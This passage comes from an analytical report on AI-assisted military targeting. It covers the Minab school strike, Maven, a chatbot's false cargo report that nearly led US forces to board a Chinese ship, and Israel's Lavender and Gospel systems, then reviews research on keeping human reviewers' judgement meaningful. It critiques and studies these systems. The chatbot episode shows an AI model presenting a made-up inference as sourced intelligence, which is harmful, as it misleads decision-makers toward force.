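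Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 deaths, including 120 children. In March, an Iranian-American journalist objected in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that every figure so far had come from the Iranian government. The research group Airwars has since spent months recording victims' names and ages from open sources, as it describes in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

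Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war. He promised to share the truth "when we have it". Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held on to it, according to Egypt Independent. In May a US commander said the inquiry was nearly finished, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters. He called it "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. By early December 2026, Central Command had apparently not published the report.

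The public account of the causes therefore depends on leaks. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* draws on unnamed officials who took part in the inquiry. Zee News and the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* credit the same details to Bloomberg, so the three articles appear to come from one investigation and do not confirm each other. CNN published a separate account in July, which the news site SAN summarised.

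| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A fence separated the school from the base by 2016, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings | Analysts of satellite images | Strong, since others can check the images |
| In 2019 an analyst recorded changes to the site in a system with no connection to the main targeting database | Unnamed officials | Plausible; SAN gives a similar account without the year |
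| The main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Unnamed officials | Probable; it fits the preliminary finding reported in March |
| Senior commanders approved some Iranian targets despite warnings that the records were outdated | Three unnamed sources, through CNN | US officials neither confirmed nor denied it |
| Some Central Command staff expected their software, the Maven Smart System, to flag outdated intelligence | Unnamed officials | Nobody has explained why they expected it |
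| Maven itself nominated the school | No source directly | Not established |

### The note in another system

The people who approved the strike did not know the building's current use. If the officials are right, an American analyst had noted relevant changes almost seven years earlier, but the note did not help because the target list came from a different database. Everyone who later checked the site against that database would have found the same outdated classification. Reviewers also checked the target against outdated records before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

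The note's contents are less clear. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* calls it "a note saying one was a school", while the Los Angeles Times mentions only remarks about modifications to the site. A note about a new wall would have been weaker evidence than a note about a school, but it should still have prompted someone to check recent images.

A design change could have supplied the fact at this step without artificial intelligence. Both systems presumably stored the site's location, so when someone opens a target record, software could find every note about the same coordinates and prompt the reviewer to answer each one before approval. Where armed forces keep intelligence systems separate for good security reasons, the record could still show that a note exists and whom to ask about it.

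Reviewers could also have caught the error from the images, which by 2018 showed a separate entrance and a playground where the database listed a military compound. A reviewer who saw a current image next to the date of the classification would have had reason to doubt the classification, even without knowing about the note.

### The warnings that commanders reportedly overrode

According to CNN's sources, however, the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review. Two of the sources said that commanders went ahead for "expediency" while building target lists in a hurry, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

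A commander who saw such a warning on the Minab record would have known that the record was overdue for review. That would have been at least some reason for doubt, so the legal presumption in favour of schools arguably applied. A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". This wording matters because the ICTY committee did not regard simple negligence as criminal. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Its report is not binding, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed it.

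However, a warning about a record's age is weak evidence about any one building. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 target records carry the warning and that five of those buildings have become schools or homes. The chance that a given warning concerns such a building is just over 1%. A commander who ignores every warning will be right 395 times and learn that ignoring warnings is usually harmless, but will also attack five civilian buildings.

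Now suppose that software compares images and finds a new wall or entrance at 20 of the 400 sites, including all five civilian ones. The chance that a flagged site is civilian rises to 5 in 20, or 25%, and people could examine 20 files by hand. A warning that described the change would be much harder to dismiss as routine, even for someone in a hurry. CNN's sources do not say whether the Minab warning gave any reason beyond the age of the record, or exactly who saw it.

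### What Maven did and did not do

Palantir's Maven combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. Its core functions are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage afterwards (Defense One, 2026). It can find potential targets by comparing open sources with military databases. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

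None of this establishes that Maven nominated the school. The Los Angeles Times reports that the site "was fed into Maven along with other potential targets" and later emerged as a recommended target for the first day. People may have proposed the site first and then used Maven to rank or schedule it. Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* reports that Central Command officers generated the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, describes software that generated hundreds of coordinates in the first 24 hours. Neither account settles who or what produced the coordinates for the school.

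Iran's representative went further and told the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the United States had used Maven and Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to identify targets and provide coordinates on the day of the strike. Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026) reports the speech. He spoke for a party to the war and relied on published reports. Unnamed people in a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database say that Central Command uses Claude for target identification, but they do not connect Claude to Minab.

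What staff believed Maven was checking may matter more for design. Some expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. If it did no such check, they were taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, which is how errors of omission arise. They also had less reason to check the intelligence themselves. They used Maven to prepare target lists in minutes, which had taken hours in earlier conflicts.

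Palantir denied that its software had caused the error and said there was no evidence that it had. It added that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to see a tool's role differently from how the contract defines it. Palantir and the officials could therefore both be right, because Maven may have worked as specified while its users relied on a check that the specification didn't include. This leaves open whether Palantir had a duty, as the vendor, to notice.

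A short list of unchecked items on each target file would have exposed the misunderstanding. Lines such as "Age of intelligence: not checked" and "Conflict with other sources: not checked" are unwelcome in a product, but they would have shown staff that they still had to do these checks themselves. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag what reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check was technically possible, though not that it would have caught the Minab error. If staff now trust it completely, they could make the same mistake with whatever it misses.

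Staff cuts had also removed a human check. Civilian harm mitigation teams map who lives near a target, estimate how many civilians are present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Hegseth's Pentagon cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one, although it later refilled a handful of posts. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not mandatory, and the officials do not know whether one would have raised questions. The team would at least have considered who used the building, in a process otherwise concerned with how it fitted the war plan.

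Minab alone cannot show whether Maven makes such mistakes more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars into Maven's early use in Somalia, found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose when the United States introduced Maven, but that does not show that the software caused the increase.

### The ship that nobody boarded

CNN's Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen reported the case of the Chinese ship in September 2026. Their *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* relies on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to their questions. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the sequence in detail:

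1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
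5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding.

One source called the report "entirely false", although CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former official said in the Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* that the government's own tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

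The commanders did not know that a chatbot had inferred the nature of the cargo. Formatting the output as a standard intelligence report made this worse. Decision-makers are used to trusting such reports, partly because the layout normally means that a trained person has assessed the sources, but here the analyst could produce the layout without that assessment. Someone might have questioned a rough page of chatbot output much earlier.

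The report template could have supplied the missing fact by requiring every important statement to link to its source document. The analyst would then have had to find a source for the claim about nuclear components, and a commander could have opened it. A label reading "inferred by software" would also help, provided that later formatting could not remove it. An analyst could still get around both measures by copying text from an outside chatbot and attaching a plausible source, but a reviewer could have checked that source before the aircraft took off.

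Human review worked in this case, but very late. The accounts do not explain what prompted the closer look. A likely reason is that boarding a Chinese ship was a single operation with an obvious risk of war. The school at Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and on a screen it probably looked much like the others. People tend to question only the decisions that seem momentous, so their review does little to protect a family in a building with a routine label.

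CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known claims about hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described two systems in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. *"A mass assassination factory"* (2023) covers the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. *"Lavender"* (2024) covers the system of that name, which marks people as suspected militants.

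Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender, an AI targeting system, marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was a man. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

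According to the officers, the army began to rely on Lavender after people checked several hundred of its results by hand and found about 90% correct. This figure is more useful than the "90% accurate" label in the earlier example because it describes the people the system had marked. At that rate, about one name in ten is still wrong, and a correct result means only that the person is linked to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, which does not necessarily make him a lawful target.

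The officers' account of how the army counted civilians shows an equally serious gap. Software reduced the number of people who had lived in a house before the war by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If a house had ten registered residents and half the area's population had fled, the software counted five people inside. But families usually leave or stay together, so the true number might well be zero or ten, or 20 if relatives had taken shelter there. Two officers said that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. With an estimate of five, a strike would pass a limit of 15 even if 20 civilians were in the house.

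The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024. The military said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm.

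The two accounts partly overlap, since a database that combines sources could also produce a score. They conflict most clearly over what the analysts did. The military described its rules, which do not prove that anyone followed them. The officers described what they did in practice, but six officers may not represent every unit or the later months of the war. The military has not published review times or rejection rates that would settle the matter.

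Less detail is available about reviews of the Gospel's output. One of Abraham's sources described working quickly through a checklist, with superiors judging staff by how many targets they produced. The Israeli military has said that the goal is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. That is sensible if it means the software should become as good as an analyst, but if it means analysts should agree with the software, it undermines the independent examination that the military says it requires.

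According to the officers, reviewers in Gaza did not have the evidence that a marked man was a fighter or know how many people were in his house at the time of the attack. A display could show the reasons for a mark, the date of the last confirmed identification and the full range of how many people might be in the house, instead of an average. The system could also require a fresh check of the house just before the strike. But the officers said that their superiors knew about the 10% error rate and accepted it. A better display would be of little use to a reviewer who had 20 seconds and orders to check only that the target was male.

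## Which design features help an operator judge?

Engineers have proposed features to help reviewers who have the time and authority to act on what they see. These range from software that assesses each object independently to warnings that reviewers can't close without giving a reason. Trials show that some of these features speed up work and lead people to accept good advice more often. There is much less evidence that they help people reject bad advice, which they would need to do to protect a family in a building wrongly listed as a target.

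### Two opinions of the same boat

De Greef and Leveringhaus proposed a partnership in 2015 in which the system stores the operator's view of the situation separately from the machine's, so that it can compare the two. A working agreement specifies in advance who does each task for each kind of object.

The idea comes from software for naval command centres. De Greef and Arciszewski (2009), in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, describe how it works for identification, the task of deciding whether a ship or aircraft is friendly, neutral or hostile. In an invented case, a small boat appears on a warship's radar 20 miles away:

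1. The system joins successive radar readings into a track and marks its identity "pending", which means that the officer hasn't looked at it yet.
2. The machine works out an identity from facts such as the boat's speed, its manoeuvres and whether it keeps to a shipping lane. It concludes that the boat is neutral.
3. The officer examines the same track. The boat came from a harbour that smugglers use, so he labels it "suspect".
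4. The system compares the two labels and signals the difference. The officer looks again, sees that the boat has followed the lane at a steady eight knots, and sends a helicopter.
5. The helicopter's crew report fishing nets and five people on deck. He changes his label to "neutral".

If the officer had overlooked the boat altogether, the system would have reacted when it reached the "identification safety range", the distance by which every track needs an identity. The machine calculates its view whether or not he is working on the same track, but how much authority that view has depends on the level of automation:

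| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Advice | Keeps its view ready for the officer to look up |
| Consent | Signals when its view differs from his |
| Veto | Acts on its own view but tells him, so that he can intervene |
| System | Acts on its own view without telling him |

A working agreement might put merchant ships on a regular route at the "system" level and small boats at "consent". The officer then spends his time on ambiguous objects while the machine handles the obvious ones.

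This division is weak because somebody has to recognise which objects are obvious. The main American database listed the school at Minab as an ordinary Revolutionary Guard facility, so an agreement that assigned the machine every site with a clear military record would have included the school. Mislabelled buildings tend to look like easy cases because the wrong label hides the ambiguity. An agreement for targeting should therefore also consider how much harm a mistake would do, and have a person judge any building where people might live, however clear its record seems.

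A working agreement determines who examines an object but not what they can see, so it cannot ensure that operators receive the morally relevant facts, although De Greef and Leveringhaus claim that it does. They are more convincing when they say that operators become responsible for the terms they agree to. They leave open what would count as negligence, but an officer who had assigned all buildings of a certain kind to the machine could hardly claim to be surprised that it played a part in the decision.

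### When both opinions rest on the same data

De Greef and Leveringhaus describe the machine as a team member with a limited but "scrupulously objective" view. They liken the partnership to two people who reach different conclusions from the same data. Comparing the two conclusions can expose a lapse of attention or a mistake in reasoning, but not an error in the data.

Suppose that an operator and a machine each classify 1,000 sites as military or civilian, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about 10 sites, and comparing their answers will expose all the other errors. But suppose that half of each one's errors come from the same outdated database. Both will then be wrong on those 50 sites, and on two or three others by chance. Comparing their answers will miss these errors, and the operator will take the machine's agreement as confirmation.

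The partnership would have worked quite well on the Vincennes. The computer showed the airliner climbing while the crew reported it descending, so the system could have flagged the difference if somebody had entered the crew's report. It would have been useless in Belgrade if the machine had used the same database as the reviewers. A second opinion on a building is therefore most useful when it comes from a different source, such as a new image or a recent patrol report.

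### Eight naval officers

*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010) tested the naval software with eight officers in a realistic simulated command centre. The software took over some of the work when an officer seemed overloaded. This improved efficiency by 60% overall and by 65% in the more complicated "asymmetrical" scenarios, with no negative side effects.

According to de Greef and Leveringhaus, the officers valued the division of labour, especially under pressure, and were relieved that they could concentrate on the harder tasks. Some said they did not fully agree with the machine but accepted, understood and respected its interpretation.

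Their approval is good evidence that experienced officers can understand such a system and would be willing to use it, but not that they judged better. An officer who accepts an interpretation he disagrees with may be working well with the machine, or he may be deferring to it when it is wrong. To tell which, one would have to know how often the machine was right when the two disagreed.

The 2009 chapter appears to describe the same trial, with four warfare officers and four assistants from the Dutch navy. Participants received signals about differences even in the runs where the machine took over no work, so the trial compared two versions of the partnership and had no runs without a second opinion. If this is the same trial, the 60% does not measure the benefit of having two separate views.

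The chapter also gives a reason not to rely on operators' own ratings of their workload. Participants rated their workload every 80 seconds on a scale from one to five, where three meant comfortable. In the runs without extra help, they left more tracks waiting and responded more slowly in smuggling scenarios than in conventional warfare scenarios, but they did not rate their workload any higher. One participant admitted that his rating should have been five for much of the time, because he had not identified every track. De Greef and Arciszewski think that participants kept their workload comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting more risk beyond it. An operator can therefore feel in control without having examined a distant boat full of people.

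The software's method of detecting overload has a flaw that would matter more in targeting. It treated a growing number of differences between the two views as one sign that the officer was struggling, and responded by giving the machine more work. But the differences would also grow if the machine were wrong, for example because its database was out of date, and the system would then transfer authority to the machine while it was making mistakes. The designers reduced this risk, but did not remove it, by combining this sign with slow reactions and the number of tracks.

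### Showing the machine's reasoning

Another approach is to show how the machine arrived at its advice, which researchers call transparency. A common model, situation-awareness-based agent transparency, has three levels. For the workshop with a family upstairs, they might look like this:

| Level | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals and proposed action | "Attack the workshop to destroy stored arms" |
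| 2 | Reasoning | "Three reports of weapons, two trucks in the yard" |
| 3 | Expected result and uncertainty | "Arms probably destroyed, no civilians expected, 70% confident" |

All three entries could faithfully represent what the software did and still not mention the family, because the software did not know about them.

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed several unmanned vehicles, and a software agent recommended two plans for each mission. Its advice was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. As transparency rose, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, and their workload and response times did not increase.

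Later experiments counted the two kinds of error separately, and their results are less reassuring. In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students chose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had to weigh how soon each would arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would use. The software recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

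Per 100 missions, the averages work out as follows:

| | Little detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations that students rejected (out of 75) | 10 or 11 | 7 |
| Wrong recommendations that students followed (out of 25) | 7 | 7 |

The extra detail made students a second faster, reduced their workload slightly and increased their trust. It also improved their choices overall, but almost entirely because they accepted more of the good advice. In targeting, this would mean that operators approve lawful targets faster but wrongly approve just as many targets as they would without the detail.

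Australian defence scientists contributed to a follow-up, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which pooled six experiments with this kind of task and found the same pattern. More detail led people to accept more correct advice, but it did not help them reject wrong advice and it made them more inclined to agree. Elsewhere, according to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, transparency usually makes people use advice more accurately, but some studies found no benefit, or found that people did worse because they agreed too readily.

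One likely reason is that people check whether an explanation makes sense without checking whether it is complete. The students had enough information to catch some of the mistakes. When the software had left out rain on a vehicle's route, the map showed the rain but the detailed graph had no symbol for it, and a missing symbol is easy to overlook. A list of every condition on the map, each marked "used" or "not used", would have shown the omission. For the workshop, the list would include the patrol's report, marked "not used".

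The 2025 experiments also tested whether people use detail better when they ask for it. On average, students asked for it in 41% of missions, and their decisions were no more accurate than when they had no choice. In one experiment, 21 of the 88 students never asked for it. A higher penalty for mistakes did not change how often students asked. A designer should therefore not put the date of a report, or the only sign of civilians, behind a button.

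### Do confidence labels help?

About half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw a label that described the software as "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The software was right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% when somewhat confident, and the students had learned these figures beforehand.

The confidence labels changed what the students did but brought no overall benefit. Students rejected about 74% of wrong recommendations when the label showed lower confidence and 64% when it showed higher confidence, but they also rejected more good recommendations with the lower label. An operator who sees "highly confident" beside a misidentified school is therefore more likely to approve the attack. This is a serious problem because software can report high confidence based on an old, consistent record.

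An older experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on aircraft icing had a better result: pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less likely to follow its mistakes. But Tatasciore and colleagues point out that this system was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so the pilots did well simply by disagreeing with it. When low-confidence recommendations are right 60% of the time, a user who rejects them all will be wrong more often than right, so she needs other evidence to judge each one. A confidence label can help her decide when to look for that evidence, but she must also be able to find it.

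### Making the operator think first

A designer can delay the machine's answer until the operator has thought about the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people and an everyday task about food. Participants either gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, had to request the AI's answer, or had to wait for it. They followed the AI's wrong answers less often with these designs than with simple explanations. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

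The low ratings are a reason not to choose targeting software by asking users what they like. An officer may prefer a screen that lets him finish quickly, and user ratings leave out the people in the building.

Withholding the machine's recommendation entirely also has a drawback. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment with unmanned vehicles. People without a recommendation showed signs of examining the available information more closely, but their decisions were slower and less accurate than those of people who had one. Delaying a recommendation therefore makes more sense than withholding it.

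Telling people to be careful does not seem to work. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, the system told participants whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully, but this did not make their use of the advice more accurate. Skitka's students did no better when ordered to verify every prompt. A pause needs to include a task that the operator cannot complete without looking at the evidence.

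Before showing its recommendation on a building, the system could require the reviewer to answer two questions: "Who uses this building now?" and "How do you know?" If she cannot answer, the building's use is in doubt, and the legal presumption that protects homes and schools may apply. Asking only "military or civilian?" would be quicker, but she could guess the answer.

An operator who has already labelled a target "military" may also defend that answer against a correct warning, as the crew of the Vincennes kept believing that an airliner was a fighter. The software should therefore withhold a recommendation to attack until the operator has answered, but show any sign of civilians immediately.

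### What the trials measured

The trials used different tasks and measures, so the table shows the direction of each effect but does not rank the features. A dash means the effect is not among the main results described here.

| Feature | Accuracy | Reliance on the machine | Workload | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine takes over work under pressure (*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, eight officers) | – | No difference in trust | No difference in ratings | Efficiency up 60% |
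| More detail about the reasoning (Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) | About four percentage points higher | More correct advice accepted, wrong advice followed as often | Slightly lower | About a second faster |
| Confidence labels (same experiment) | No net change | Lower with "somewhat confident", higher with "highly confident" | No net change | No net change |
| Detail on request (Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) | No reliable gain | More trust than with little detail, in one experiment | Higher in one of two experiments | No reliable gain |
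| No recommendation (Gegoff and colleagues) | Lower | Closer look at the information | – | Slower |
| Instruction to slow down and check (*Calibrating reliance on automated advice*) | No gain | – | – | – |
| Own answer first, request or wait (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) | – | Less wrong reliance than with explanations | – | – |

Only the naval trial, one of the oldest studies, used serving personnel. The newer experiments are better at distinguishing good reliance from bad, but their participants were students who could find all the evidence on one screen and learned after each mission whether they had been right. A reviewer in a targeting headquarters often has neither advantage.

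### Evidence against the target

Displays of contrary evidence address the problem most directly. The simplest kind puts the facts against an attack next to the facts in favour, as the Navy's experimental display did after the Vincennes disaster. For every proposed target, the software would search separately for signs of civilian use, such as laundry, playground markings, a new entrance or a patrol's remark.

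A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks proposes a more ambitious version, an AI "red team" that would continuously challenge targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It suggests the software could also point out sensitivities among allies and find relevant precedents. The commentary reports no trial of the idea, and it acknowledges that questioning the machine can use up the time the machine saved.

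A red team could easily become useless. If the same language model writes the cases for and against an attack, both may depend on the same mistaken summary. And if the red team's task is to object to every target, including those that deserve no objection, reviewers will stop reading its objections.

Software that raises objections to a proposed strike should report only those the operator can check, and should give the source of each, as in "A patrol saw two children at the upper window on 14 June." If it finds no objections, it should list where it looked, because finding no contrary evidence in three weapons reports is much weaker support for a strike than finding none in a month of daily images. Even a good display may not change a decision, so a trial would have to measure how often operators act on objections that turn out to be right.

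### Where a fact came from and how old it is

With provenance marks, the entry "arms store" in the workshop's file might read "Last confirmed 26 months ago; three reports, two of them copies of the first." This corrects the impression a merged record can give that the information is recent and supported by several sources.

The mark should show when someone last checked what the building was for. If it showed the last edit, correcting a spelling mistake would make an old classification look new. Each fact also needs its own date.

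How much a date matters depends on how quickly the fact can change. Suppose that 2% of the buildings in a town change their use each month because people are fleeing the fighting. The chance that a particular building has kept the same use for 26 months is:

0.98²⁶ ≈ 0.59

So there is about a 41% chance that the building has changed. In a quiet area where only 0.2% change each month, the chance is about 5%. A rule that flags every record older than a year would treat the two buildings alike. It would also flag old records of bridges, whose positions rarely change, and miss a house that a family entered last week. Designers could set different age limits for different facts, with a much shorter one for the number of people in a house than for its position.

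No experiment described here tested whether marking database entries with their date and source leads reviewers to reject wrong targets. The case for these marks rests mainly on past accidents in which the missing date or source would have been relevant. Adding them to an old database takes a lot of work because somebody has to find out where each entry came from. Until that is done, many entries would have to be marked "source unknown", which is still useful to a reviewer who would otherwise have assumed the source was good.

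### Warnings that require a reason

A reviewer can close an ordinary warning with a click. If she has to record a reason for going ahead, she must at least read the warning, and the next person in the chain can see that reason. The records can later show which reasons preceded mistakes.

The evidence for requiring a written justification is indirect and mixed. Having to justify their performance helped participants in one of Skitka's experiments but made no significant difference to trained pilots. People under pressure can also write something meaningless. At Minab, commanders reportedly overrode warnings about old records for the sake of "expediency", and they could have entered that word in a text box as their justification.

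An operator's reason for proceeding should address the specific warning. If the software reports a new entrance, she might write "image from this morning shows that the entrance leads to a guardroom"; "military necessity" would not address the warning. The form should also let her record that a superior ordered her to proceed, and name him. Otherwise the log will make the decision look like hers alone.

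Such a warning works only if it is rare. Suppose a reviewer handles 40 files a day and needs ten minutes to investigate a warning properly. If 30 files carry one, the investigations would take five hours a day. She will probably start pasting in "checked, no change", which falsely assures the next person who reads the file. Three warnings a day would take half an hour. The designer therefore has to require a reason only for specific signs of civilian use and show weaker doubts as plain notes. Some real errors will then carry only a note, which a busy reviewer may miss.

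### How much fits on one screen?

Each feature takes time, and a reviewer who gets all of them may not read any properly. Suppose she has ten minutes to review the workshop. She needs a minute to write down who uses the building, a minute to read the machine's reasoning and another to read the evidence against an attack. Checking the provenance of 12 facts at ten seconds each takes two minutes. That leaves five minutes, but two warnings would take ten minutes each. Puscas adds that operators need more training as interfaces become more complex, which takes time before they review any files.

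The benefits of different features do not simply add up. In the 2024 experiment, students who had both detailed reasoning and confidence labels did no better than those who had only the reasoning. A force that combines several features has to test them together, with the number of files and the time limits that its reviewers will face.

If the review cannot take longer, the best thing to remove from the screen is the machine's reasoning, since in the experiments it mainly encouraged people to accept advice. The screen should keep the question about who uses the building now, the strongest evidence against an attack, and the date when somebody last checked.

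## How can a duty to preserve judgement become a testable requirement?

If an army's contract said only that targeting software must preserve the operator's judgement, the manufacturer could claim to have complied and nobody could show otherwise. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe this problem in civilian law, where virtually any arrangement could count as compliant without concrete standards. Engineers need to turn the duty into a requirement that a system can fail to meet.

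### From a value to a requirement

In value-sensitive design, designers ask early on which values a technology affects, and keep asking throughout its development. The textbook *Designing for Values* counts everyone the technology affects as a stakeholder. For targeting software, this includes both the officer at the screen and the people in the targeted building. Those people can't attend a design workshop, so somebody has to represent them.

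The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a tool for this called the value hierarchy. It has three levels: a value, norms for respecting it, and design requirements concrete enough to build and check. Delft Design for Values (2018), an institute at Delft University of Technology, mentions his example of chicken housing. The value there could be animal welfare, and one norm could be that hens need room to move. A design requirement specifies how much room, as EU law does in requiring at least 750 square centimetres of cage per hen.

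*How do we integrate these values in our solution*, a guide from the European farm-technology project IoF2020, has an example closer to decision support. If the value is the user's autonomy, a norm might forbid steering her decisions, and the requirements might be to show her every option with its pros and cons. The guide points out that the levels can't be deduced from each other. Another designer could start from autonomy and arrive at different requirements. A hierarchy therefore can't prove that a requirement is the right one, but critics can use it to find the exact step they disagree with.

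### Tracking and tracing

For weapons, the value at the top is often meaningful human control, and the best-known attempt to define it comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They set two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". "System" here covers the people and their interfaces as well as the software.
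- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects.

They take the idea of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and apply it to a soldier who wants to know whether there are children at a target. Her method is reliable only if it would detect any children who were there and would not indicate any if there were none. In the workshop's file, the entry "no civilians observed" fails this condition if the camera can't see the floor where the family lives.

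A method can also give correct answers for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Software that labels a building "military" because there are trucks in the yard would likewise do well until it mislabelled a school where trucks were parked.

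Testers can check for tracking directly by preparing pairs of files that differ in one fact. For example, a patrol saw children at the window in one file and nobody in the other. If operators approve both equally often, the system isn't tracking the presence of children. Other pairs should differ only in something irrelevant, such as the order of the reports, and the decisions for those pairs should stay the same.

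Tracing needs a different test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap in which programmers know the limits of a weapon but don't feel responsible for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets the tracing condition. If the leaked accounts are right, there was a similar gap in the Minab strike, with some staff expecting Maven to flag outdated intelligence while Palantir considered the data somebody else's responsibility. Giving staff a short quiz on which checks the software performs, and marking it against the specification, could have revealed the misunderstanding before the war.

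Both conditions can hold during a war crime. A commander might know that a weapon can't comply with the law and use it for that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, since they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for good conduct. Tests based on their conditions can show that somebody is in a position to answer for an attack, but not that the attack is permissible.

### Four properties

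To give engineers something easier to use, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) derives four properties from tracking and tracing and illustrates them with self-driving cars and hiring software. The table applies the properties to targeting and adds a possible check for each.

| Property | In targeting software | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain" and stays inside it | It may rank depots in open country, but not buildings where people might live | Submit files from outside the domain and count how many it ranks anyway |
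| People and software have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's limits | The operator knows what the software means by "confirmed" | Ask operators to define each label |
| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | The reviewer has the facts, the time and the power to stop an attack | Count how often a superior reverses an override, and how quickly |
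| Explicit links connect what the software does to people who are aware of their responsibility | A log names whoever set a threshold, changed a label or approved a target | Pick an old approval at random and see whether the log leads to every decision behind it |

The domain in the first row is based on an idea from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this to cover what a system ought to do, as well as what it can do. For example, a hammer can be used as a weapon, but that is not an acceptable use.

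They adopt the rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A reviewer with 20 seconds for each target may have full authority to refuse, but she lacks the ability to find out whether she should.

They think a system that completely lacks one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four doesn't guarantee it. They leave open how much of each is enough, saying it depends on the context. That is reasonable, but a contract has to state a figure.

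### The TNO methods

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, describe how a project might work towards such figures. They divide the job into analysis, design and evaluation.

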